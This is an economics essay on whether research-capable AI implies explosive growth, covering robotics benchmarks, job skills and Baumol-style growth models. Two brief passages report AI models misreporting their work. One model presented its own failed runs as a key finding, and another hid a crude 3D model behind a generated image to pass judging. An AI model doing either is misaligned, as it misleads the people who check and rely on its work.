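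These laboratories also show a weakness in Erdil and Barnett's assumption that an AI able to do physical research would have abilities that carry over to most other jobs. The robots at Ginkgo are carts that each hold a single instrument, with an arm and a track for moving standard plates of samples. Engineers redesigned the work so that machines could do it without anything like a human hand. The ability to move plates does not carry over to bathing a patient or rewiring a kitchen, so premise 2 might be false even if a biology lab needed no people.

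Redesigning laboratories this way also takes human labor. In a commentary on AutoDNA, summarized by NetEase Tech, James Zou of Stanford warns that without standard connections between AI agents and instruments, each autonomous lab could become a custom engineering project. Some of the work would then move from bench technicians to the people who build and maintain the machines.

### Which prediction has held up

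Karnofsky's expectation looks right for research tasks. AI proved two major theorems and beat experts at designing AI experiments, while people still did most care work and skilled manual work. Erdil and Barnett can fairly reply that they never doubted AI's potential at abstract reasoning. But they also presented agency and long-term coherence as obstacles, and AI has overcome much of that difficulty in work done entirely on computers.

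For whole research jobs, the answer depends on the field. No AI has clearly taken over every part of a mathematician's or an AI researcher's job, and choosing problems is the most obvious gap. Still, the forecasters discussed in the previous section expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, AI will probably automate AI research before a large share of ordinary jobs, contrary to Erdil and Barnett's prediction. AI companies have a reason to aim for this order because automating their own research would improve everything they sell. In laboratory science, Erdil and Barnett have been right so far, because people still choose the questions, check the plans and interpret some of the results. An AI could take over a lead scientist's job sooner than Erdil and Barnett's task list suggests, but only by leaving the bench work to others.

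Erdil and Barnett's argument is stronger when applied to whole fields. Even the most automated biology and chemistry laboratories still need people to supply, repair and supervise them, and medicine also needs people to run trials. AI research needs chips, and Erdil and Barnett point out that AI could speed up chip production only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain. Mathematics comes closest to an exception, because a computer can both find a proof and check it.

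Research-capable AI therefore gives little support to the reply that premise 2 follows from premise 1. Such an AI could do all the thinking in a laboratory and have technicians or purpose-built robots do the rest, without acquiring the skills of a nurse or an electrician. How much the lack of those skills matters for growth depends partly on how much of the economy's work needs them.

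## What skills the rest of the economy requires

Rewiring an old kitchen involves tasks that a mathematician doesn't have to do to prove theorems. The electrician has to feed cable through cramped walls and work out what the last electrician did. Somebody has to turn the owner's request, which may be only for "more sockets", into a plan, agree on a price, and keep the family happy while the power is off. At the end, the electrician signs a certificate confirming that the wiring is safe.

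An electrician working in a kitchen needs five skills that an AI with research ability would not obviously have: dexterity in unfamiliar places, learning on the job, finishing long and loosely specified projects, dealing with people, and checking work and taking responsibility for it. An AI that lacked only one of these skills could help the electrician a great deal but could not replace them.

### Dexterity and movement

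Nurses, cooks, cleaners, mechanics and builders must work with their hands, usually in places that weren't designed for machines. Most people find this sort of work easier than algebra, but machines mastered algebra first, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. In *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs*, Ma writes that high-level reasoning takes little computation, while basic sensing and movement take a lot.

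In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation. Animals have been seeing, balancing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die young. Natural selection has therefore made us so good at these things that we hardly notice doing them. Abstract reasoning is far more recent, so evolution has had little time to improve it. People are not especially good at it, which makes it easier for a machine to match them.

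Another possible explanation is a lack of data. The internet contains an enormous amount of written reasoning but few records of what a hand does when it threads a cable. If missing data is the problem, dexterity could improve quickly once companies collect it, whereas dexterity should stay hard for a long time if evolution's head start is the main problem. It would count against the evolutionary account if machines learned ancient skills before recent ones, or if models built mainly for text and code learned to control robots with little extra training.

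There is some evidence of both. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, found that robots already delivered food in several cities and moved goods around warehouses, while most tasks that involved handling or assembling objects remained in the lab. Finding one's way around is a much older skill than using a screwdriver. (It's not a clean test, since a delivery robot can use wheels and avoid the problem of walking.)

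General-purpose language models have also become surprisingly good at controlling robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee giving GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asking it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth version was very good. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of dexterity challenges for robots said he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He had expected turning a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots managed without one.

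Robot control is also improving faster than before. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares robot-control systems across many benchmarks, using the best system of October 2024 as a reference. For two years, the leading system's odds of outscoring that reference doubled about every five months. Since September 2026, they have doubled about every five weeks. The top two systems are now language models.

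Data from Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, also bear on whether research ability brings dexterity with it. Among 21 language models, the better programmers were usually better at controlling robots, as expected, since they control robots by writing code. But the newest leaders in robot control do much better than their coding or general test scores would predict. Playground believes that AI companies have trained these models specifically for robots. If so, general ability brings some dexterity, but the rest has to come from deliberate training.

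How much physical skill AI still lacks depends on the task. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands, attempting ten household and industrial tasks ten times each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting parts onto a cart. But in 90 attempts by all the models together, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. One likely reason is that a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it, while piano keys stay in place.

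Results on physical robots are also mixed. The robotics company XDOF had models control two-armed robots through 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

Robots do best in factories and warehouses, where engineers can keep the surroundings predictable. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest robot-control model in November 2026. In a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and packed them in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. Google did not disclose how many trials it ran or how fast the robot worked, as the Chinese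 outlet iFeng Tech (2026) pointed out, so the robot is hard to compare with a human worker.

Whether 96% is good enough depends on how serious a mistake is. A robot that fumbles one bracket in 25 would make 20 mistakes in 500, and somebody would have to find and fix them. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that the robots already at work in warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time. The new Google model was further from that standard on less familiar jobs. Zhidx (2026), another Chinese outlet, reported that it closed a toolbox in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. Its predecessor had failed every attempt at both tasks.

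Premise 2 also requires machines to cost no more than people. Playground reports that on the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, the best language model finished only one in ten, taking about 30 minutes and $115 of computing per completed task. If progress since September continued for a year, the best model would finish nine in ten, taking three minutes and $12 for each. At the pace of the previous two years, it would finish only about a quarter. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, but extrapolating from the year before would have been less accurate, because precision tasks showed no measurable progress from August 2025 to August 2026, and then the leading model's odds of success on them rose 21-fold in three months.

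Rivière and Denain found that robots typically took three to ten times as long as people, but longer working hours can make up for some of this. A robot that works at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day does almost seven hours of human work. They considered the main bottleneck to be transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without retraining. A company can design a warehouse around its robots, but a robot doing an electrician's job would have to work in kitchens it had never seen. As of February 2026, no robot had come close to assembling a piece of IKEA furniture that it had not trained on. In the nearest attempt, a robot held planks in position while a person put in the screws.

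### Learning on the job

Even a nurse with excellent training may need weeks to become useful on a new ward. They have to learn where things are, which doctor to call at night, and what is normal for each patient. Most jobs, including research, involve some learning of this kind.

Training sets an AI model's internal parameters, which normally stay fixed once people start using it. To remember what happened yesterday, the model has to reread a record or its own notes. This works well for things that are easy to write down, such as the code for the medicine cabinet, but less well for knowing how tight a bandage should feel. But once one copy of the model has written down something useful, every other copy can read it, whereas every new nurse has to learn the ward again.

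In its robot test, Artificial Analysis gave the model five practice attempts in different rooms before scoring each task, and let it write notes and code for later use. The model was then tested in ten new rooms, starting each time with a fresh copy of those files. The failures with laundry therefore happened after practice. Five attempts is not many, but most adults could load an unfamiliar washing machine on their first try.

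Robots can also learn from demonstrations, in which a person operates the robot by remote control and a model learns to imitate the movements. This may take hundreds of repetitions, but Rivière and Denain report that the company Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of demonstrations for most of one set of difficult tasks. However, the robots succeeded only around half the time, and the company did not show that a robot trained to open one lock could open another.

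Office work has a similar problem with unwritten standards. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research organization, do regularly. They showed Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one. The model crammed in far too much information, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart. In general, the models were worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined tasks such as data analysis.

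This evidence is thin because none of these tests followed an AI through months in the same job, where people gain much of their experience. A better test would give an AI and a new employee the same job for six months and compare how much each improved.

### Long projects with loose instructions

Architects, event planners, film producers and company founders often start with only a rough idea of what somebody wants. They have to decide what the job is, break it into parts, notice when something has gone wrong and know when to stop. This may be hard for AI because there is no clear score to train on and because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

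The best-known test of this kind of work is the Remote Labor Index. It consists of 240 projects from freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and web design, and half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan. The AI gets the client's brief and files and must produce finished work. Human judges compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well as the professional.

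When the index came out in October 2025, the best rate was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Hinchcliffe (2026) reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. AI may soon solve most of the index.

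The length of a project does not seem to be the main difficulty for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. In minutes, models finished some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours, but they could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a fast-moving video game. This fits the mathematical results in the previous section, where AI worked for days on problems that were very hard but precisely stated.

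AI models have more trouble with loose instructions. On Epoch's own work, the two best models met 65% of the organization's standards for employees, but Hong and colleagues say that a person who handed in any of this work would have had to revise it. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard.

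Other tests give higher scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Another benchmark, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the AI works without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. Claims about what AI can do at work may go out of date very quickly, because models released within months of each other differ this much.

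Even a perfect score on a benchmark would not mean that AI could do the whole job, because benchmarks leave out much of the work before and after each task. One Remote Labor Index project asks for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The files include photographs and measurements, so someone had already visited the room to take them. Someone had also found the client, agreed on a fee and written down what the client wanted. After delivering the design, an architect might have to deal with a client who changes their mind, a builder who finds a pipe in the wrong place, or a leak two years later.

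GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, has much the same limitation because it also judges finished pieces of work. Hinchcliffe warns that a 41.3% automation rate does not mean that AI could do 41.3% of jobs. AI with that rate might raise output by much less than 41.3% if people still had to do all the other work surrounding the project. Or it might change an occupation completely if the project was the expensive part and clients were happy to do the rest themselves.

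### Dealing with people

Teachers, salespeople, managers, nurses and police officers spend much of their time getting other people to do things, or helping them when they are upset. This may be hard for AI to learn because the results can be slow and ambiguous. A manager who promotes the wrong person may not find out for a year, and even then may not know whether the promotion was the mistake. The relevant facts are also often unwritten. Everyone in an office may know that two colleagues can't work together, even though nobody has written it down.

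Language models start with a large advantage in social skills. They have learned from far more arguments, apologies and negotiations than any person could read, and they don't get tired or lose their temper. An AI may well already be better than the average manager at writing a tactful email. But a manager also needs to notice when someone has gone quiet in a meeting, and to have the standing to do something about it.

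Benchmarks of paid work provide little evidence about which skills the rest of the economy requires. The Remote Labor Index replaces the client with a written brief, so it doesn't test dealing with a client. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the newest Claude model is "almost" AGI, but under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer. He acknowledges that this definition excludes dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

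Researchers could actually run the email test described earlier by giving some teams a human manager and others an AI manager, then comparing their results after a year. But this would be expensive and would involve deceiving the staff.

### Checking work and answering for it

Auditors, editors, building inspectors and senior doctors spend much of their time deciding whether other people's work is good enough. As AI does more of the work, judging that work might become the main job left for people.

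*Some Simple Economics of AGI* models this with two costs. The cost of having a machine do a piece of work falls exponentially, but the cost of having a person check it hardly falls, because people cannot read or think much faster than before and need years of experience to become good judges. Machines can therefore soon do far more work than people can check, and human checking becomes the scarce input that limits growth.

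The paper also gives reasons why the shortage might get worse. Companies that use AI in place of junior staff will later have fewer experienced people to do the checking. And a company may profit from releasing unchecked work if somebody else bears much of the damage. In that case, output might grow quickly for a while without anyone knowing how much of it was good.

The time people spend checking AI's work could limit how much it raises output. Suppose a firm has 100 projects that would each take a person 11.5 hours, or 1,150 hours in all. An AI does them almost instantly, and a person spends an hour checking each one. If 41.3% pass and people redo the rest from scratch, the firm needs about 775 hours, so output per hour of human work rises by a little under half. If every project passed but the firm still checked them all, it would need 100 hours. Output per hour would then be 11.5 times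 as high as without AI, and a faster AI would not raise it further.

The model assumes that the work must be checked and that only people can check it. The second assumption already fails in mathematics, where programs such as Lean can check proofs, and in much of programming, where software can test other software.

Elsewhere, AI cannot yet judge work reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four older models matched that of human judges. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. Its pass rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was also more than twice that of people. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator to hide how crude its 3D model was. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and the Center explains that an AI judge has the same difficulty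 with professional software as the AI whose work it is judging.

But this explanation suggests that machine judges will improve as AI gets better at using software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Machine checking is also useful before it is good enough to replace people. The Center had one AI agent criticize each project and another revise it until the first agent accepted it, and this improved the work. However, models with similar training may miss the same mistakes, in which case adding more AI judges would not help much.

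People may not have to check everything either. Factories inspect only a sample of the screws they make. If an AI's error rate were low and stable, a person could check one project in a hundred, and the limit in the example above would be a hundred times higher. Sampling would be reasonable for advertising videos but not for bridges, where a single missed error could kill people. It would also be risky if the AI could tell which projects people were going to inspect.

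Being accountable for work is separate from having the skill to do it. When an electrician signs a certificate, the owner can hold them responsible, and they can lose their license. An AI has no money or license to lose. The company that provides it could accept liability instead and buy insurance, as carmakers do for faulty brakes. If the law allowed this, a few people could be accountable for an enormous amount of machine work. But if the law required a licensed person to inspect every kitchen, even a perfect robot electrician would have to wait for an inspector.

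### How fast each gap is closing

AI is catching up with humans fastest on projects done on a computer. The best AI's score on the Remote Labor Index rose from near zero to 41.3% in about a year, and vague instructions now seem to be a bigger obstacle than project length. Robots' scores on dexterity benchmarks are also improving very quickly, though from a lower level and with only a few months of rapid progress as evidence.

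Robots are probably catching up more slowly with human dexterity in unfamiliar homes and on building sites. They need to cope with whatever they find there, make very few mistakes and cost less than a person. A doubled benchmark score does not show that they can do all of this at once. Even if they could, companies would still have to build them in large numbers. AI may be slower still to take on responsibility, because that depends on legislatures, courts and insurers as well as on AI itself.

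Learning on the job and dealing with people are the least well measured, so confident forecasts about them, optimistic or pessimistic, deserve suspicion. Machine checking falls in between. It works very well for proofs and badly for bathroom designs, and there are too few repeated measurements to say how fast it is improving.

On current trends, machines will take over most desk work well before they can rewire a kitchen or run a hospital ward. AI that matches human researchers could therefore arrive while much of the economy's work still depends on people.

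## Growth when some tasks stay with people

If machines can do most of the economy's work but people still have to do the rest, how far output can rise depends on how much work is left to people and how well other goods and services can substitute for it. Someone who can't get a concert ticket may be happy with a recording, but someone who needs surgery can't replace the surgeon with more of other goods.

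Economists measure how easily one task can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one task rises by 1% relative to another, buyers use σ percent less of it relative to the other. If σ is above 1, they switch enough that the task takes up a smaller share of their spending, but if σ is below 1, they switch too little to offset the higher price, and its share grows.

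### Why a scarce task can hold back the rest

In an economy with σ = 0.5, output depends on productivity in each task exactly as a journey's average speed depends on the speed over each stretch of road. If a journey has ten equal stretches that each take an hour to walk, and a train covers nine of them instantly, the journey takes one hour instead of ten, so the average speed is ten times higher. No train can raise it further. If the last stretch is impassable, the average speed is zero, however good the train is.

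Growth models use a general version of this calculation. For a large number of equally important tasks, it is

*Y* = (average of *X*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where *X* is the amount of each task that the economy performs and *Y* is total output. With σ = 0.5 the first exponent is −1, so the formula averages 1/*X* across the tasks, like hours per stretch of road, and then inverts the result.

For any σ below 1, the first exponent is negative, so a task done in unlimited quantity adds nothing to the average. The scarce tasks still add as much as before, which puts a ceiling on output. If any substantial group of tasks shrinks to zero, output does too.

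With σ = 2, losing a tenth of all tasks would lower output by only 19%, and unlimited amounts of another tenth would make output unlimited. Even at σ = 1, unlimited amounts of some tasks would make output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, consider σ below 1 the natural case because being infinitely good at a few things would hardly make an economy infinitely rich.

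### Three versions of the same idea

Baumol (1967) described this problem in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, long before anyone applied it to AI. Buyers of air conditioners don't care how much labor went into them, so factories can keep finding ways to use less. But a half-hour performance by a horn quintet takes two and a half hours of players' time, and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce it. Musicians could take other jobs, so their wages rise along with those of factory workers. The cost of a concert therefore rises without limit relative to the cost of an air conditioner, a pattern known as Baumol's cost disease.

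The result depends on demand. If people always spend the same share of their income on concerts (σ = 1), they hear fewer and fewer concerts for each air conditioner they buy. If they insist on the same ratio of concerts to air conditioners (σ = 0), more and more workers have to become musicians, and Baumol showed that growth then fades toward zero. For example, if half the workforce starts in each activity and factory productivity grows by 3% a year, total output grows by 1.5% a year at first but by about 0.5% after 50 years, when 82% of workers are musicians. When σ is between 0 and 1, people hear fewer and fewer concerts per air conditioner but spend a growing share of their income on them.

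Baumol included retailing in his list of stagnant activities, but its total factor productivity in the United States rose by 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2017, according to the data that Jones and Tonetti use. That was faster than the average for US private business since 1950. An activity that looks stagnant may become more productive once more of it is automated.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) focuses on quality, and its model multiplies together the quality of every task in a production process. One badly done task can therefore ruin the whole product. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. In the model, if ten tasks each preserve 95% of a product's value, the product ends up with 60% of its full value. If machines did nine of the tasks perfectly, this would rise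 to 95%. But if a person did the tenth task so badly that half the value was lost, the product could never exceed 50% of its full value. Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a production process, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combined Baumol's reasoning with automation. This is the model behind Davidson's cheese sandwich. Machines do the automated tasks, people do the others, and σ is below 1. Automating another task spreads the machines over more tasks and concentrates the same number of people on fewer. The second effect matters more because the human tasks are the scarce ones, so automation has the same effect as making people more productive. It raises output only if there are more machines per automated task than people per human task, because otherwise it moves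 work from people to machines that are even scarcer.

### How much output could rise

Let *f* be the fraction of tasks left to people. To start with, every task gets the same amount of labor and equipment, and we can set both *X* and *Y* at 1. Machines then make a fraction 1 − *f* of the tasks unlimited. Those tasks drop out of the average, which falls from 1 to *f*. Raising *f* to the power σ/(σ − 1) gives the new level of output:

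*f*^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

If people keep a tenth of tasks and σ = 0.5, output rises tenfold, as the traveler's speed did. If they keep a quarter and σ = 1/3, output doubles.

But the people who used to do the automated tasks are now free. If they all move to the remaining tasks and take their equipment with them, each remaining task gets 1/*f* times as much labor and equipment as before. Output rises by that factor as well, which gives

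*f*^(−1/(1 − σ)).

The tenfold gain becomes a hundredfold gain, and the doubling becomes an eightfold rise. This is like the traveler also covering the last stretch of the journey ten times as fast.

The table shows how many times higher output would be in several cases.

| Tasks left to people | σ | Nobody moves | Everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 2 | 8 |
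| 10% | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 7.2 | 720 |

The top row corresponds to an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026). Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so unlimited software would make the economy only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti show that the gain would be 0.7% if σ were 0.25 and 6% if it were 0.75. They also model machines becoming infinitely good at half of all paid human work, which makes up a third of the economy. With σ = 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. In the same model, output would rise by nearly half if the displaced office workers all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there.

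Erdil and Besiroglu get the hundredfold gain from the same kind of model. They assume that people keep only a tenth of tasks and that everyone moves into those tasks, whereas Jones and Tonetti leave much more of the economy unautomated and don't reallocate the remaining inputs. The model is compatible with both results, so anyone who quotes one has to defend the assumptions behind it.

The 2% gain in the software example comes from having unlimited amounts of what software already does. If better software took over the work of accountants, it would reduce the fraction of tasks left to people, which could raise output by much more than 2%. Jones expects AI to change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

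### A large rise and lasting growth

Both formulas give a one-time rise in output, which economists call a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting increase in the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a level effect could be large enough to produce explosive growth for a while, even if people kept some essential tasks permanently.

The growth rate would depend on how long the change took. An eightfold rise spread evenly over 10 years means growth of about 23% a year. Over 40 years it means about 5% a year, which is fast for the world as a whole, though single countries have grown faster. For growth to average 30% a year, an eightfold rise would have to happen within eight years and a hundredfold rise within about 17. Companies would have to build the machines, reorganize their work and retrain their staff in that time. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that long delays are possible and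 consider this argument less robust than their others.

The condition for accelerating growth given earlier, *a* + *r* > 1, helps to explain why the surge would end. Suppose that AI does the research, so that *r* stays at 0.32. With σ = 0.5 and a tenth of tasks left to people, *a*, the response of output to accumulable inputs, starts at 0.9 if the economy performs equal amounts of every task. The sum is then 1.22, so growth accelerates. But as machines accumulate, human work becomes relatively scarce and *a* falls. Once the economy performs about four times as much of each automated task as of each human one, *a* is down to 0.68 and growth stops accelerating. At ninety times as much, *a* is only 0.09, and adding machines barely raises output.

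After the surge, growth would depend on how quickly people got better at the tasks they kept. Jones and Tonetti assume an improvement of 0.5% a year, so the boom could end in slower growth than today's, though people would still be far richer than before. *Beware arguments from cost disease* (2025) argues against using Baumol to play down AI, because overall growth can stagnate even if much of the economy is radically transformed and living standards rise greatly.

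### Growth through continuing automation

So far *f* has fallen once and then stayed put. Now suppose that machines take over a fraction *x* of the remaining human tasks every year. If *x* is 2%, people keep 98% of their tasks after one year, about 96% after two, and so on. The fraction left to people shrinks at rate *x*, and since output per worker is proportional to *f*^(−1/(1 − σ)), it grows at a rate of about

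*x*/(1 − σ).

With σ = 0.5 and *x* = 2%, growth is about 4% a year. It stays at that rate as long as the automation continues, because each round automates some of the scarce tasks and concentrates people on the rest.

Aghion and colleagues simulated a case like this in which output grows by 2% a year. People end up doing a tiny fraction of tasks but still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the tasks they keep are essential and expensive. At least in this model, nearly complete automation is compatible with ordinary growth and wage shares.

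Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in US private business since 1950. With σ = 0.3, the formula then gives growth of about 2.4%, close to actual US growth. The estimate of *x* is rough because they had ChatGPT list tasks and judge how far each had been automated in each decade. If it is roughly right, AI would have to automate work at about the historical pace just to maintain current growth.

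For the economy to grow 30% a year, machines would have to take over about 12% of the remaining human tasks every year if σ is 0.5, or about 17% if it is 0.3. At 12%, people would keep about a quarter of their current tasks after ten years and 7% after twenty, so explosive growth could last two decades without full substitution. Growth could accelerate if *x* kept rising, for example because a richer economy did more research that made more tasks automatable. This fits the model of fast automation in *Bridging Distant Ideas*.

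Output has a ceiling if a fixed fraction of tasks stays with people forever. This is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that people will still be doing something essential at any given time, which does not imply a ceiling. Jones and Tonetti consider an intermediate case, in which some task always needs a person but the fraction of such tasks shrinks toward zero, and find examples both with and without explosive growth. Growth could therefore explode even if Premise 2 is false on every date from now on.

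A permanent ceiling might also make no difference for a long time. Jones and Tonetti simulated one economy in which 3% of tasks could never be automated and another in which machines eventually did everything. When machines improved at the pace typical of private business, the two economies grew almost identically for the next 75 years. Growth picked up slowly in both, and income per person in 2060 was only 13% above its earlier trend. When every kind of machine improved as fast as computers have, growth passed 6% a year by 2030 and approached 10% by 2040. Income became infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. The speed of automation may therefore matter more this century than the last few percent of tasks, although those tasks could matter within a few decades if machines improve fast enough.

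Rising wages are a reason to expect automation to continue. Scarcity would push up plumbers' wages, for example, until an expensive robot plumber was worth buying. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, extend this reasoning to the whole economy, arguing that if machines can be built for all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. Legal bans and a preference for human company could still keep some tasks with people.

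### What the formulas assume

The hundredfold gain assumes that everybody displaced by machines can do the remaining work as well as those already doing it. If nobody can, the gain is tenfold. If half of them can and the rest stop working, each remaining task gets 5.5 times as much labor as before, and output rises 55-fold. Workers can shift to the remaining tasks most easily within their own jobs. When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others, which is the mechanism in *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb. A radiologist who no longer reads routine scans can talk to more patients the same afternoon. Changing jobs is harder. An unemployed programmer might take years to become a competent nurse, and by Kremer's reasoning a ward could not make up for poor nursing by hiring twice as many former programmers.

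Counting tasks also works only if they are equally important. Otherwise, *f* should be the share of spending that went to the remaining tasks before automation. Suppose people keep a tenth of all tasks, but those tasks account for half of all spending. With σ = 0.5, output then doubles if nobody moves to the remaining tasks and quadruples if everybody does, whereas counting tasks would give tenfold and hundredfold increases. Erdil and Besiroglu say they have no good information about *f* and see no obvious reason within this argument why it should be below 25%.

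The supply of machines is always limited. In the hundredfold case, if machines let the economy perform ten times as much of each automated task as before, output rises only tenfold. Reaching half of the maximum gain takes 90 times as much of every automated task, and getting above 90% of it takes 1,000 times as much. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million AI workers equivalent to people, fewer than there are people in the US labor force. Companies have added much more hardware since then, but multiplying the whole economy's automated work by 90 would also take factories, robots and energy. For the same reason, if automation gets too far ahead of investment, growth cannot follow *x*/(1 − σ) and would depend instead on how quickly the economy could build more machines.

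The gain in output depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. If a tenth of tasks are left to people and everybody is free to move into them, output rises 100-fold when σ is 0.5, about 27-fold when it is 0.3 and about 13-fold when it is 0.1. Even if tasks could not substitute for one another at all, output would still rise tenfold, because ten times as many people would be doing each remaining task. If nobody moves, output rises only 2.7-fold when σ is 0.3 and about 30% when it is 0.1.

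The formulas also treat σ as constant, but it could easily change as the economy does. People might make the easy substitutions first, such as eating frozen meals at home because restaurants have become expensive. Substitution would then get harder, since more frozen food would not help someone who needed a nurse. If σ fell in this way, a formula based on today's value would overstate the gain. But σ might also rise as engineers redesign work to avoid the steps that need a person, much as Ginkgo did when it put laboratory instruments on carts. It may also differ between parts of the economy. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* describes an economy in which inputs to production are complements but consumers switch easily between finished goods. There, a missing input could stop the production of one good without doing much harm overall, because people would buy something else.

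Finally, the ceiling depends on how productive people can become in the tasks they keep. If better equipment let every nurse, judge and electrician do twice as much work of the same quality, the ceiling would double. Denying premise 2 therefore rules out endlessly accelerating growth only if a fixed share of essential tasks stays with people and their productivity in those tasks is limited. Even then, output could rise tenfold or a hundredfold before reaching the ceiling, and if that happened within a decade or so, growth would be explosive for several years.

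## Growth when only research is automated

AI that only did research could still make an economy richer, because workers such as nurses and electricians would use what it discovered. But growth theory gives weaker grounds for expecting rapid growth when people still do much of the production than when machines can fully replace them. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, since machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it.

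### The condition for accelerating growth

Erdil and Besiroglu use a model with two equations. The first gives output:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*a*,

where *A* is technology, *K* is the stock of everything the economy can accumulate, and *a* is the response of output to *K*, as before. If people still do the production work, *K* consists only of buildings and equipment. The second equation gives the growth rate of technology. Leaving out a constant, it is

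*R*^λ / *A*^φ,

where *R* is research effort. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of discovery, because some of them duplicate each other's work. If φ is above zero, each advance makes the next one harder to find. The returns to research, *r*, are λ/φ. With *r* = 0.32, a permanent doubling of research effort eventually makes technology about 25% better than it would otherwise have been.

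A government that doubles its research budget today cannot quickly double its number of scientists. If machines do the research, doubling the budget can double the number of researchers, so research effort can grow as fast as output. The condition given earlier, *a* + *r* > 1, assumes that it does, with 1% more output paying for 1% more equipment and 1% more research.

The table uses *r* = 0.32. For an economy in which people do the production, it uses *a* = 0.35, roughly capital's share of income.

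| Research | Production | *a* | *a* + *r* | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Machines | 1 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Machines | People with equipment | 0.35 | 0.67 | No |
| Machines | People without equipment | 0 | 0.32 | No |

In the last row, *r* itself would have to exceed 1, because research would be the only thing that extra output could improve.

Automating research still raises growth when the sum is 0.67. If the workforce grows by 1% a year, output in this model grows by about 1.5% a year in the long run when a fixed share of people do the research, and by about 2% when machines do it.

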